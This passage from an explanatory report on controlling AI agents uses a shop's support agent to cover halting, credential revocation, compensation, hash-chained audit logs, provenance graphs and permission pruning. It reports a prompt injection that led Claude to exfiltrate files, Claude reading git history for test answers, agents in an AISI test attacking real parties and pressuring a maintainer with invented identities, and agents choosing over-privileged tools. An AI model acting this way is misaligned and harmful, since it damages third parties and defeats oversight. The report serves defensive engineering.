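| Reduce to read-only | Order lookups continue, but refunds and replies stop | A mistaken lookup can expose more data to the model |
| Shut down | The run ends and nobody can resume it | Completed payments and sent emails remain |

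A person or a program has to decide when to move from one response to the next. Anthropic reports that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often. Relying on users to interrupt works only if they are watching and understand what the agent is doing. Khan and colleagues use separate monitoring programs, which can apply fixed rules or look for unusual patterns. At the shop, where nobody watches the agent all day, a limit on refunds per hour is more dependable than relying on an employee to notice problems.

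A pause may also not stop every action. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout functions of several agent frameworks and found failures in frameworks that were designed independently. If an agent requests two calls at once, the second may run while a person is still considering the first. An external gate that every action must pass through can hold both calls until the person decides.

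### A halt within 200 milliseconds

Khan and colleagues give an example of a guarantee that a hospital agent will be halted within 200 milliseconds, with 99.9% reliability, but it covers only attempts to open patient records without consent. This guarantee would be hard to meet, and it still wouldn't prevent every harm. A mail server can accept a message in less than 200 milliseconds, and a database can return many records, so the halt could come after the first email or query was complete and prevent only the next one. If the clock starts only when a monitor notices the problem, even more could happen before the halt.

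A single irreversible action needs a check before it runs. Stopping an agent quickly is more useful when harm accumulates. If a faulty agent sends ten emails a second, about two more go out if it is halted after 200 milliseconds, and about 600 if an employee takes a minute to react.

At 99.9% reliability, about ten of 10,000 halts would fail. Whether this is acceptable depends on what each failure allows. Ten extra refunds would cost the shop at most €500, but a hospital can't take back ten patients' records once someone has copied them. A shop that stopped its agent 20 times a year would see one failure in 50 years on average.

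That average is reassuring only if failures are independent. A supervisor program that has crashed will miss every halt until someone restarts it, and an attacker may try to cause the crash. The shop should have a second way to stop the agent that doesn't use the same software, such as cutting the machine's network connection through the cloud provider.

### What a stop leaves behind

Ending an agent's program doesn't cancel its credentials, so stopping the agent fully also requires revoking them. Cowork's session tokens make this easier, because revoking one leaves the user's own credentials valid. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that revocation should extend to every credential derived from the original, including those of sub-agents. It also notes that a service will keep accepting a revoked credential until the revocation reaches it. If a payment system updates its list of revoked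 credentials every five minutes, a stolen credential may keep working for up to five minutes after it is revoked. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this risk.

Programs the agent has started may also keep running after it stops, so the launcher has to stop the whole group of processes and remove any jobs the agent has scheduled.

Unfinished transactions are harder to handle. Suppose the agent has recorded a refund and the payment system has paid it, but the agent is stopped before it replies to the customer. If the refund was justified, an employee should finish the job by writing to the customer. If it was fraudulent, the shop has to reverse the completed steps.

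One established method is the saga pattern, which database researchers described in 1987 and several agent systems have since adapted (*POLAR*, 2026). Each step has a compensating action, and after a failure the system runs these actions in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs the agent's actions and uses declared pairs of action and compensation, so the model doesn't have to work out a repair during a failure. For the fraudulent refund, the shop would first try to recover the money, which may need the customer's cooperation, and then cancel the entry, which is easy.

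Compensation therefore can't restore everything. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always roll back to an earlier point, from its changes to the outside world, which software can only partly reverse. Rolling back the context alone can cause harm. A restarted agent with no record of the €35 refund may find the email unanswered and pay again. The payment system should refuse a second payment with the same reference. Few systems address these problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

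Delaying a hard-to-reverse step is often easier than undoing it. *Cordon* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction and holds back its irreversible effects until software has checked the task. The shop could pay approved refunds at the end of each day instead of immediately. Customers would wait a few hours longer, but an employee who stopped the agent at noon could cancel every refund from that morning. The agent would have to tell customers that their refund is under review, because the shop can't withdraw a promise as easily as it can cancel an unpaid refund.

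## Recording and auditing what the agent did

An employee who stops the support agent at noon still has to find out which of the morning's refunds were wrong. The agent's own account is poor evidence, because the model that made the mistake would also write the explanation. The shop needs software outside the model to record what the agent does as it happens, in a place the agent can't write to.

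### What one record holds

Suppose the agent refunded €45 on order 1041 for three broken mugs, but the order turns out to contain only one mug, which cost €15. The record of that refund could look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent and user | support-agent, acting on an email from customer 3307 |
| Manifest | Version 3 |
| Request | Email 881 |
| Proposed call | issue_refunds, order 1041, €45, "broken" |
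| Gate decision | Allow, under rule 4 |
| Approver | None required |
| Executed call | €45 on order 1041 |
| Result | Paid, reference 5520 |
| Data behind the call | Email 881 and the result of one order query |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record that also stores the proposed call separately from the call that ran. An auditor can then tell whether a wrong amount came from the model or was introduced later by the software around it. The record also includes fingerprints of the agent's program and tools, and the text an approver saw before deciding. When one agent hands work to another, the record adds who delegated the work and with what rights.

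The record doesn't need to contain the whole email. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes storing the content separately, so that each record holds only a hash of the content and a pointer to it. A hash is a fixed-length number that a program calculates from data, and it changes if the data change.

### A chain of hashes

Anyone with access to an ordinary log file can edit it. An employee who had approved an excessive refund for a friend could lower the amount in the log afterwards. A hash chain exposes such edits, because each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

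hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that uses the standard hash function SHA-256 and, for the first entry, a fixed value in place of the previous hash. A checking program recalculates the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

For example, a toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund in euros and keeps the last two digits. The starting value is 13.

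| Entry | Refund | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €20 | 13 | 7 × 13 + 20 = 111 | 11 |
| 2 | €45 | 11 | 7 × 11 + 45 = 122 | 22 |
| 3 | €35 | 22 | 7 × 22 + 35 = 189 | 89 |

Suppose someone now changes the second refund to €15. The calculation for entry 2 gives 92, but the log still has 22, so the check fails there. If the person also replaces 22 with 92, the check fails at entry 3, which still contains 22 as the previous hash. To hide the change, the person has to recalculate every later entry, and the chain then ends in 79 instead of 89.

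With the toy function, another amount that gives the same hash is easy to find, but SHA-256 makes this infeasible in practice. SHA-256 also covers the whole entry, so changing the order number or approver would break the chain too.

### Tampering and gaps that the chain misses

A completely recalculated chain is internally consistent, so only someone who already holds the old final hash, 89, can tell that the log has changed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which concerns robots controlled by language models, therefore has the system regularly sign the latest hash or deposit it with a separate trusted service. The interval between deposits determines how much recent history an attacker could rewrite unnoticed.

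Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits but missed the one to the final entry, which no later entry covered. Grouping the entries into batches of 100 and storing a combined hash for each batch also exposed that edit. But the researchers could detect a second log that branched from the first and recorded different events only by comparing it with hashes stored externally.

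They deposited the hashes on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. The shop doesn't need a blockchain. The researchers think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and they recommend a blockchain for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party. The shop could email the latest hash to its outside accountant every evening.

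An entry can also be false from the start. An attacker who controls the machine that writes the log can record a €45 refund as €15, and the hash chain will protect the false figure just as it would a true one. Earlier entries remain trustworthy if someone outside the system holds a hash from later in the chain.

The chain also doesn't reveal an event that never reached the recorder. If a script paid refunds without passing the gate, the log would have no entry for them and no broken hash. The shop can look for such gaps by comparing the log with records that other software keeps. Every payment on the payment provider's statement should have one matching refund in the log, and a payment without a match means something bypassed the recorder. This comparison works less well for reading data, which often leaves no second record.

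### Tracing a wrong refund to an email

A chronological list of events doesn't show which event led to which. In AGENTSAFE, Khan and colleagues propose an Action Provenance Graph, which links prompts, plans, tool calls, intermediate reasoning and outcomes so that an auditor can trace a result back to its causes. The graph also includes people's decisions to approve, change or refuse an action. The paper describes what the graph should contain but not how software would determine the links.

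*Agent-Sentry* (2026) is more specific. Its graph has a node for the user's request and for each tool call. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first supplied a value that the second used, and the arrow's label is the argument that received the value. For the mugs, with the email tool's call as a node, the graph is small:

```
read email 881 --order 1041-->       query order
read email 881 --order 1041-->       refund
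read email 881 --amount €45-->       refund
read email 881 --reason "broken"-->  refund
```

The auditor starts at the refund and follows the arrows backwards. All three arguments came from the customer's email. The order query returned one mug at €15, but no arrow leads from that result to the refund, so the agent looked up the order and then used the customer's figure. To prevent this, the gate should compare each refund with the price of the items in the order.

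A value deserves more suspicion the more untrusted sources it has passed through in a row. For example, an email might send an assistant to a shared document that contains an attacker's account number, which the assistant then uses in a payment. *Agent-Sentry* counts these consecutive sources and regards two or more as a sign of a disguised injection. If a value's source matches no node in the graph, the system treats it as hostile.

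Arrows that trace each argument to its source still miss some causes. A hostile email could cause the agent to refund the mug at its correct price even though the mug never broke. The amount would then come from the database, and nothing in the graph would look odd. The record therefore also has to list everything the model had read before the call. This list narrows down which texts could have changed the model's output but doesn't prove which one did.

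Khan and colleagues also include the model's reasoning in the graph, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between providers and versions, it may contain private information, and some providers' contracts may forbid storing it. Reasoning text could give an auditor a useful lead, but it is no more reliable than the agent's plans, so the shop doesn't need to record it.

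Once the auditor has identified a hostile email, they can also follow the graph's arrows forwards to see which other actions used its content. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on such records, argues that they should support recovery as well as explanation, for instance by helping to isolate contaminated data or return to a safe earlier state. It treats recovery as the main unsolved problem.

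### What recording costs and what auditors recover

Keeping such records takes little time or storage. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, the full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for a typical event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the recorder was closing a batch. An agent that answers 200 emails a day and creates six records for each would produce about 224 megabytes of records a year, not counting the emails themselves.

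Reported delays in other systems are similarly small next to a model's response time. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that hash-chained recording handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, though it was 93 times slower than adding plain entries to a list. *CascadeLedger* (2026), which audits requests passed between several language models rather than tool calls, needed 1,168 bytes and 0.24 milliseconds for a typical request.

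Losing records is a more serious problem than the delay. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, the log was complete when only one program wrote to it at a time. With two programs writing at once, 9.7% of records disappeared, and with eight, 31.3%. A lock that lets only one program write at a time prevented any loss but made each write about 4.5 times slower. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without a warning, so an auditor could have mistaken an incomplete log for a complete one.

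Searching the log can also become slow. In a log of 50,000 lines, finding the oldest record took 676 milliseconds. Reading the file from the end cut the time for recent records from 164 milliseconds to under 1 millisecond, but finding the oldest still took 228 milliseconds. This matters if the gate searches the log before each action, for example to check that nobody has already used an approval.

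There is less evidence on how much auditors can reconstruct. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in simulated logs and asked five questions about it, such as which document contained the injection, which policy check had applied and whether one agent had delegated the harmful action to another. They could answer all five without errors by searching labelled fields. When they searched the text instead, the query for the policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, and they could not reconstruct the chain of causes.

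This shows the value of labelled fields, but the researchers wrote both the incidents and the questions, and compared their system with plain text logs instead of an established audit product. Nobody in the test had to investigate a real failure without knowing in advance what to look for.

### Removing rights that the agent doesn't use

With complete records, the shop can compare the capabilities it granted with those the agent used. Large gaps are common in cloud computing. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 applications that run as small cloud functions and found that they had 683 permissions on average and needed 2.4. A few very broad grants raised the average number of permissions; the typical application had nine and needed one. The study used an analysis tool to infer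 what the applications needed, so its figures don't depend on what was logged.

Cloud providers have automated the comparison. Amazon Web Services (AWS) reports permissions that an account role hasn't used within a chosen period, according to its *IAM Access Analyzer findings*. In AWS's example, an administrator sees that a testing role has never used its rights to change virtual servers and removes those rights.

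Suppose the support agent's manifest has grown to 20 capabilities over a year, and the last 90 days of records show that the agent used six of them.

| Capabilities | Number | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Used, such as reading support emails and issuing small refunds | 6 | Keep, and check whether the limits can be tighter |
| Left over from a spring sale, such as creating discount codes | 7 | Remove |
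| Added for a second warehouse that never opened | 4 | Remove |
| Rarely needed, such as larger refunds during a product recall | 3 | Remove from the daily scope, restore on request |

The log shows only that 14 capabilities went unused. Someone who knows the business has to separate the 11 leftovers from the 3 the shop will need again. If recalls happen about once a year at random, the chance that a 90-day period contains none is e^(−90/365), or about 78%. The shop would need around three years of records to cut that chance to 5%, and by then the agent's job would probably have changed.

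AWS's tools have the same difficulty. The default period is 90 days, and AWS's *unused access findings* describe it as fixed for one service. AWS says an administrator can dismiss a finding if the role is still necessary. For an agent, restoring a rarely used right on request is safer than leaving it in place, if an employee can do so quickly. A recall comes with enough warning for this, but a leaking valve would not, so the owner of the right to shut it off should keep that right active however rarely the agent uses it.

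Use isn't proof of need either. If a hijacked agent has exported the orders table every night, the log shows a capability in regular use. *CreepScope* therefore distinguishes four sets of rights:

- those the owner granted
- those the agent can reach through its active credentials
- those it exercised
- those the task required

An old password in a settings file would add a right to the second set that is missing from the first, so comparing the manifest with the log wouldn't reveal it. *CreepScope* also separates rights that the current step doesn't need from rights that no remaining step needs, which software can withdraw without interrupting the task. For instance, once the agent has paid a refund and only has to write the reply, it no longer needs the refund tool for that email.

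The number of capabilities removed is a poor measure of the risk removed. After the shop deletes eleven unused rights, the agent can still lose money every day through the refund tool. If no refund in 90 days of records exceeded €38, the shop could lower the cap to €40 and send larger claims to an employee.

### What refusals reveal

As with the blocked connections to the carrier's website, a refusal can point to a missing capability or to an attack, so the shop has to know what led to it. Suppose the gate refused 60 calls in the same 90 days. In 41 of them, the agent tried to write to the carrier's claims address after ordinary complaints from 38 customers. Another 12 came after customers wrote from an address that didn't match their order. The other seven were attempts to export every customer's data, all after the same email.

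For the first group, an employee can add the claims address to the manifest. The second calls for a way to confirm a customer's identity, because relaxing the rule would let strangers claim refunds. The third is a reason to search for other emails from the same sender, but not to change the scope. A count of refusals would not have separated the three groups.

Khan and colleagues also propose tracking how often the system sends actions to a person and how often that person overrules it. A high approval rate can reflect either sound requests or approval fatigue, so the shop should also re-examine a sample of approved cases using the full record.

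### Logging duties in the European Union

Keeping such records will be a legal duty for some systems. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system is on the market. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. These include the time of each use, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

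The EU AI Act also requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* notes that deployers, the organisations that use a system, have a similar six-month duty.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. According to the National Law Review, the original date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026, and these uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

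A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. This test may be difficult to apply to agents, because their owners can keep adding tools and it isn't obvious when a new tool amounts to a significant change of design.

The shop's agent probably isn't high-risk, because answering emails and refunding €50 are not on that list. That could change if the shop also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, since this could count as credit assessment.

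The EU AI Act doesn't prescribe hash chains. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary event logs are not enough to comply, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation or oversight that doesn't happen in practice. A log might show that an employee approved a refund but not that the carrier's delivery record was missing from the screen. No authority is bound to adopt the paper's interpretation, but storing what the approver saw adds little overhead and is useful to an auditor whatever the law requires.

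### Full logs and customers' privacy

A log with enough detail to explain every refund also contains customers' names, addresses and complaints. A thief might learn more from it than from the orders database, and data protection law restricts how long the shop may keep these details.

Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce the conflict by chaining only the hashes and a few facts such as the tool and the time. The contents stay in a separate, encrypted store with a different key for each event. An auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. Destroying a key makes that event's contents unreadable while the chain remains valid. But software can recalculate each event's key from a batch key, so deleting one customer's data means replacing the batch key too. They don't claim that this design satisfies the EU's data protection rules.

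Hashes can also reveal short contents. There are only 5,000 possible refund amounts between one cent and €50, so anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. Adding a random value to the content before hashing prevents this, as long as the random value is stored with the encrypted content.

Anthropic ran into the same conflict with its business customers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the company stopped offering immediate deletion for its most capable models and kept data for 30 days, because serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Regulated firms objected to another company holding their data. Anthropic then announced that customers could keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the logs and sends warnings to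 the customer, who must provide staff to handle them.

The shop could keep two kinds of record for different periods. To review unused rights, it needs only the tool, the time and the gate's decision, and it could keep these for several years with little risk to customers if it removes their names. It could delete the emails after a few months, once most disputes are over. If a complaint about the mugs came later, an auditor could still see that the €45 came from email 881, but could no longer read what the customer had claimed.

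## What a single permitted call can still do

The shop lost €30 on the €45 refund for three broken mugs because the order contained only one. The refund passed every control the shop had set, since the customer wrote from the verified address, the order existed and the amount was below the cap.

This is a permitted but unintended action, one that every control allows but the person who set the scope did not want. Let A be the set of calls the controls allow, and I the set the shop would want if it examined each call with all the facts. A permitted but unintended action is in A but not in I. Refusing the agent's helpful email to the parcel carrier was the opposite error, because that call was in I but not in A.

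Breaking out of a sandbox is a different failure, in which a call outside A takes effect anyway. It requires a flaw in the enforcing software and ends when that flaw is fixed. Such a fix would not have stopped the mug refund, and the shop's start-up test would not have revealed the problem either.

The shop can work out A from its manifest and its rules. Nobody has written I down, and parts of it depend on facts that software can't check, so some gap between the two will remain. The gap has four common causes, and each has a remedy that narrows it.

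### A rule coarser than the intention

Two colleagues share an office email address, and each has used it to order the same €30 teapot with her own card. One writes that her teapot arrived cracked but doesn't give an order number. The agent finds both orders and refunds the wrong one, sending €30 to the colleague whose teapot was fine. The gate allows the call because the order exists, its owner's address matches the verified sender, and the amount matches the teapot's price.

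The shop meant to refund the person who received the broken item. Its rule compares addresses because the mail system can verify them. The remedy is to add another fact to the rule that separates the two cases. Here the gate could count the orders from that address that contain a teapot and, if there is more than one, refuse the refund until the customer gives an order number. The count comes from the database, so the model can't change it.

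The new condition also delays some honest customers, who have to answer another email because they once ordered the same thing twice. If the shop can't check whether a claim is true, as when a customer lies about a broken mug, it has to keep the cap low or send the claim to an employee.

Removing a resource is sometimes easier than describing its improper uses. Anthropic reports that Claude has searched a project's git history, the record of its earlier versions, for the answers to a coding test. Claude presumably needed to read the project, and permission to read it can easily cover the earlier versions too. The testers could have supplied a copy without the history.

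Anthropic also observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A rule that worked for an older model may therefore be too coarse for a newer one doing the same job.

### An allowed address that offers more than the job needs

The shop lets one script contact the carrier's tracking service. Suppose the carrier also lets shops redirect parcels using the same network address and key. A customer writes that she will be away and asks whether a neighbour could take her parcel. The script looks up the parcel and then redirects it. The shop deliberately left delivery address changes out of the agent's scope, but the egress allowlist checks only where a connection goes.

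Anthropic learned of the same weakness in Cowork from an outside report. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's own service to function, so that address was on its allowlist. In the reported case, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to an account on that service that the attacker controlled. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The VM and the proxy both worked as configured, and the proxy let the upload through because the address was on the allowlist.

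Anthropic had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and this case is why it now treats each entry as a grant of capabilities. If F(d) is the set of functions available at destination d, an allowlist with the entries d₁ to dₙ grants

F(d₁) ∪ F(d₂) ∪ … ∪ F(dₙ)

The developer may have had only one function of each service in mind. The owner of a service can also add functions later, which widens the grant without any change to the allowlist.

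A service with many customers is an especially broad allowlist entry, because its address doesn't identify who receives the data. The user's account and the attacker's account were both at Anthropic's address. Anthropic added a proxy inside the VM that passes requests to the service only if they carry the token issued to that VM, so a request with an attacker's key now fails. Blocking all uploads would also have stopped the leak, but a product may need uploads for its ordinary work. The proxy also blocks requests that would make the service fetch material from elsewhere on the agent's behalf.

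The check has to run inside the VM because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request. The attacker's upload looked like an ordinary customer storing files. Anthropic also warns that after hostile text has steered an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. It therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, although this adds delay and doesn't catch everything.

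The shop's simplest remedy is to ask the carrier for a key that can only read tracking data. The carrier would then refuse to redirect a parcel whatever the script requested. If the carrier offers only one kind of key, the shop can write a small tool that accepts a tracking number and returns the delivery scans. The script would call this tool and no longer need a network connection.

### Read-only in name

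Suppose the carrier has no such key, and the shop uses its proxy to limit the script to requests that read pages. The tracking page has a link that customers open to accept a new delivery day. The proxy treats opening a link as reading a page, so it allows the request, but this carrier books the new day as soon as the link is opened. A script that opens every link on the page to look for delivery scans would change the delivery day by accident.

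"Read-only" can refer to a tool's description, the kind of request or the effect on the data. The shop cares about the effect, so the best place to enforce the limit is in the system that holds the data, which the shop does through its database account. Anthropic considers an agent with read-only access to a database suitable for much wider use than one that can write to a live system. That is sensible if the database enforces the restriction, but much less so if only the tool's name suggests it.

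The shop doesn't control the carrier's system, so it has to test the route. It can create a test parcel, note its delivery day and address, send each kind of request the script may make, and check whether anything changed. Any request that changes something counts as a write, whatever the carrier calls it. Anthropic similarly recommends trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first. Remote tools can change after approval, so the shop should repeat its test periodically. Even repeated tests can find only changes the shop can see.

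A file's name can mislead in the same way. A folder the agent is allowed to use can contain a link to a file elsewhere on the computer. Anthropic warns that software must follow such links before it checks the path, because otherwise it applies the folder's rule to a file outside the folder.

### Files that other software acts on

The shop lets the agent save a daily table of refund claims that it couldn't settle, so that an employee can review them. The table goes into a shared folder, which an accounting program checks every night for payments to make. The table's columns happen to match the format the program reads, so the program pays every claim, including one for €400.

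The agent was allowed to write the file, and the accounting program was allowed to make payments. The €50 cap didn't apply because nobody called the refund tool. Like Hardy's compiler, the accounting program used its own rights on behalf of whoever had written the file. Permission to write a file can therefore give an agent as much power as the rights of every program that later acts on that file.

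The Claude Code vulnerabilities that involved settings files were similar, except that an attacker had written the file instead of the agent. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait until the user had agreed to trust the folder before reading or running its settings. Anthropic advises developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

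The program that later acts on the file can also be the agent itself. Many agents keep notes, standing instructions and the state of scheduled jobs between sessions, and load them at every start. If a hostile instruction gets into one of these files, the agent reloads it each time, perhaps long after anyone could connect it with the original email. Anthropic expects that checks at the start of a session will need to become more common.

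The shop should list every place where the agent can write, the programs that read each one, and what they do with the contents. The table of claims belongs in a folder that only people open. The accounting program should also refuse any payment that doesn't match an approved refund in the gate's log. This check is the stronger measure because it still works if an employee moves the table to the wrong folder.

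### Open internet access in a government test

The broadest allowlist permits every address. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, used this setting in a hacking test in July 2026. AISI opened access deliberately so that agents could download tools, whereas access in Anthropic's hacking tests had been open because of a misunderstanding.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted a security challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

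| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. Its investigation found no resulting harm, and the institute published the findings on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed further cases on the same day.

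No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. The network connection that the agents needed for downloading tools also let them write to strangers. GitHub, which hosts the software project, confirmed that some of the agents' activity broke its terms of service. Much of the activity also took many calls, and its harm came from their combination.

Several conditions made such behaviour more likely than in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and nothing monitored the runs live. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. The error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

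Ten runs in 122, about 8%, is the rate for a difficult hacking task with safeguards off, not for agent misbehaviour in general. It also depends heavily on which models AISI included and how often it ran each. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI adds that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent and were not separate incidents. It can't yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. It has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

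The results show that capable models can use a general permission in ways an experienced tester didn't foresee. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and acknowledges that it didn't revisit this decision quickly enough. It now requires a justification for internet access in each evaluation and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. Restricting agents to one service may not be enough. In OpenAI's incident of July 2026, the only permitted network route led to an internal service for installing software packages, but the agents still broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by exploiting a series of vulnerabilities.

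### Choosing between a narrow and a broad tool

Even in routine work, the support agent has choices within its scope. To find out when one parcel will arrive, it can query one order, or it can export the whole orders table and search it with a script. Both methods are permitted and give the right answer, but the export needlessly puts every customer's data in a file.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, the study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents make such choices, using eleven models and 544 scenarios. Each scenario has one task and six tools, three with ordinary rights and three with broader ones. Two language models and human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone, so an agent never needed a broad one. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can do so through the normal personnel system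 or by writing directly to the database, which skips the usual checks.

Each ordinary tool fails on the first call with a temporary error, such as a maintenance outage, and works on the second. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a broad tool before trying every ordinary one.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did this in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed.

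The rate of over-privileged choices also depended on the kind of privilege. Qwen3.5-397B made such choices in 45.7% of the scenarios where the broad tools bypassed a safety check, but in only 13.1% of those where the tools affected more users or systems than necessary. An agent that has just met an obstacle may be more likely to choose a tool described as skipping it, though the experiment doesn't establish the reason for the difference.

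Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For Ministral-8B, another small model, the rate of over-privileged choices fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. This is understandable, because changing an employee's manager isn't harmful in itself.

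Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with ordinary tools. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell to 27.0%, and its performance on general tests dropped only a little. The training scenarios didn't overlap with the test but followed the same design, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools.

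Developers who can't retrain a model can still give it more information. Parkinson and colleagues had proposed showing an agent the cost of each right, but had no evidence that this would change its behaviour. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, an experiment from October 2026, provides some evidence that it does. The researchers ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. In one condition, each tool's description ended with a label that gave its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Another condition instructed the model to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after an error. A third combined the labels with the instruction. Nothing enforced either of them.

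The first four columns of figures give the share of scenarios with an over-privileged choice. The last two give the share that the agent completed without using any broad tool.

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Completed safely, no help | Completed safely, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
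| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The second column of figures overstates how well the labels worked. Once an agent has tried all three ordinary tools, the benchmark no longer counts choosing a broad one as over-privileged, although a second call to any ordinary tool would have succeeded. With labels alone, DeepSeek's over-privileged choices fell by 12.9 percentage points, but the share of scenarios in which it used a broad tool after trying all three ordinary ones rose by 21.3 points. On most models, labels mainly delayed the use of broad tools. Adding the instruction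 prevented it more often, probably because the instruction tells the agent to retry.

Even with both the instruction and the labels, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of the scenarios without using a broad tool. Claude usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The table counts this as a failure, but it may be what an owner would want. Llama often called tools that didn't exist, and it completed far fewer tasks with labels than without them. Claude and GPT-5.2 had more safe completions with the instruction alone than with the combination.

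The effect depended on what the labels said. When the researchers replaced them with a typical response time in the same format, over-privileged choices didn't fall significantly on any model and rose significantly on two. But in a smaller test on two of the models, most of the effect remained when 30% of the costs were random. Models will therefore follow wrong labels too, so the shop should write the labels itself rather than accept them from a tool's supplier.

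Both studies used simulated tools and scripted errors, and neither included the strongest models available in October 2026. The October labels separated ordinary tools from broad ones perfectly, which real labels may not do. The researchers treat labels as an easy addition to enforcement, not a substitute for it, and they haven't tested labels and an enforced budget together.

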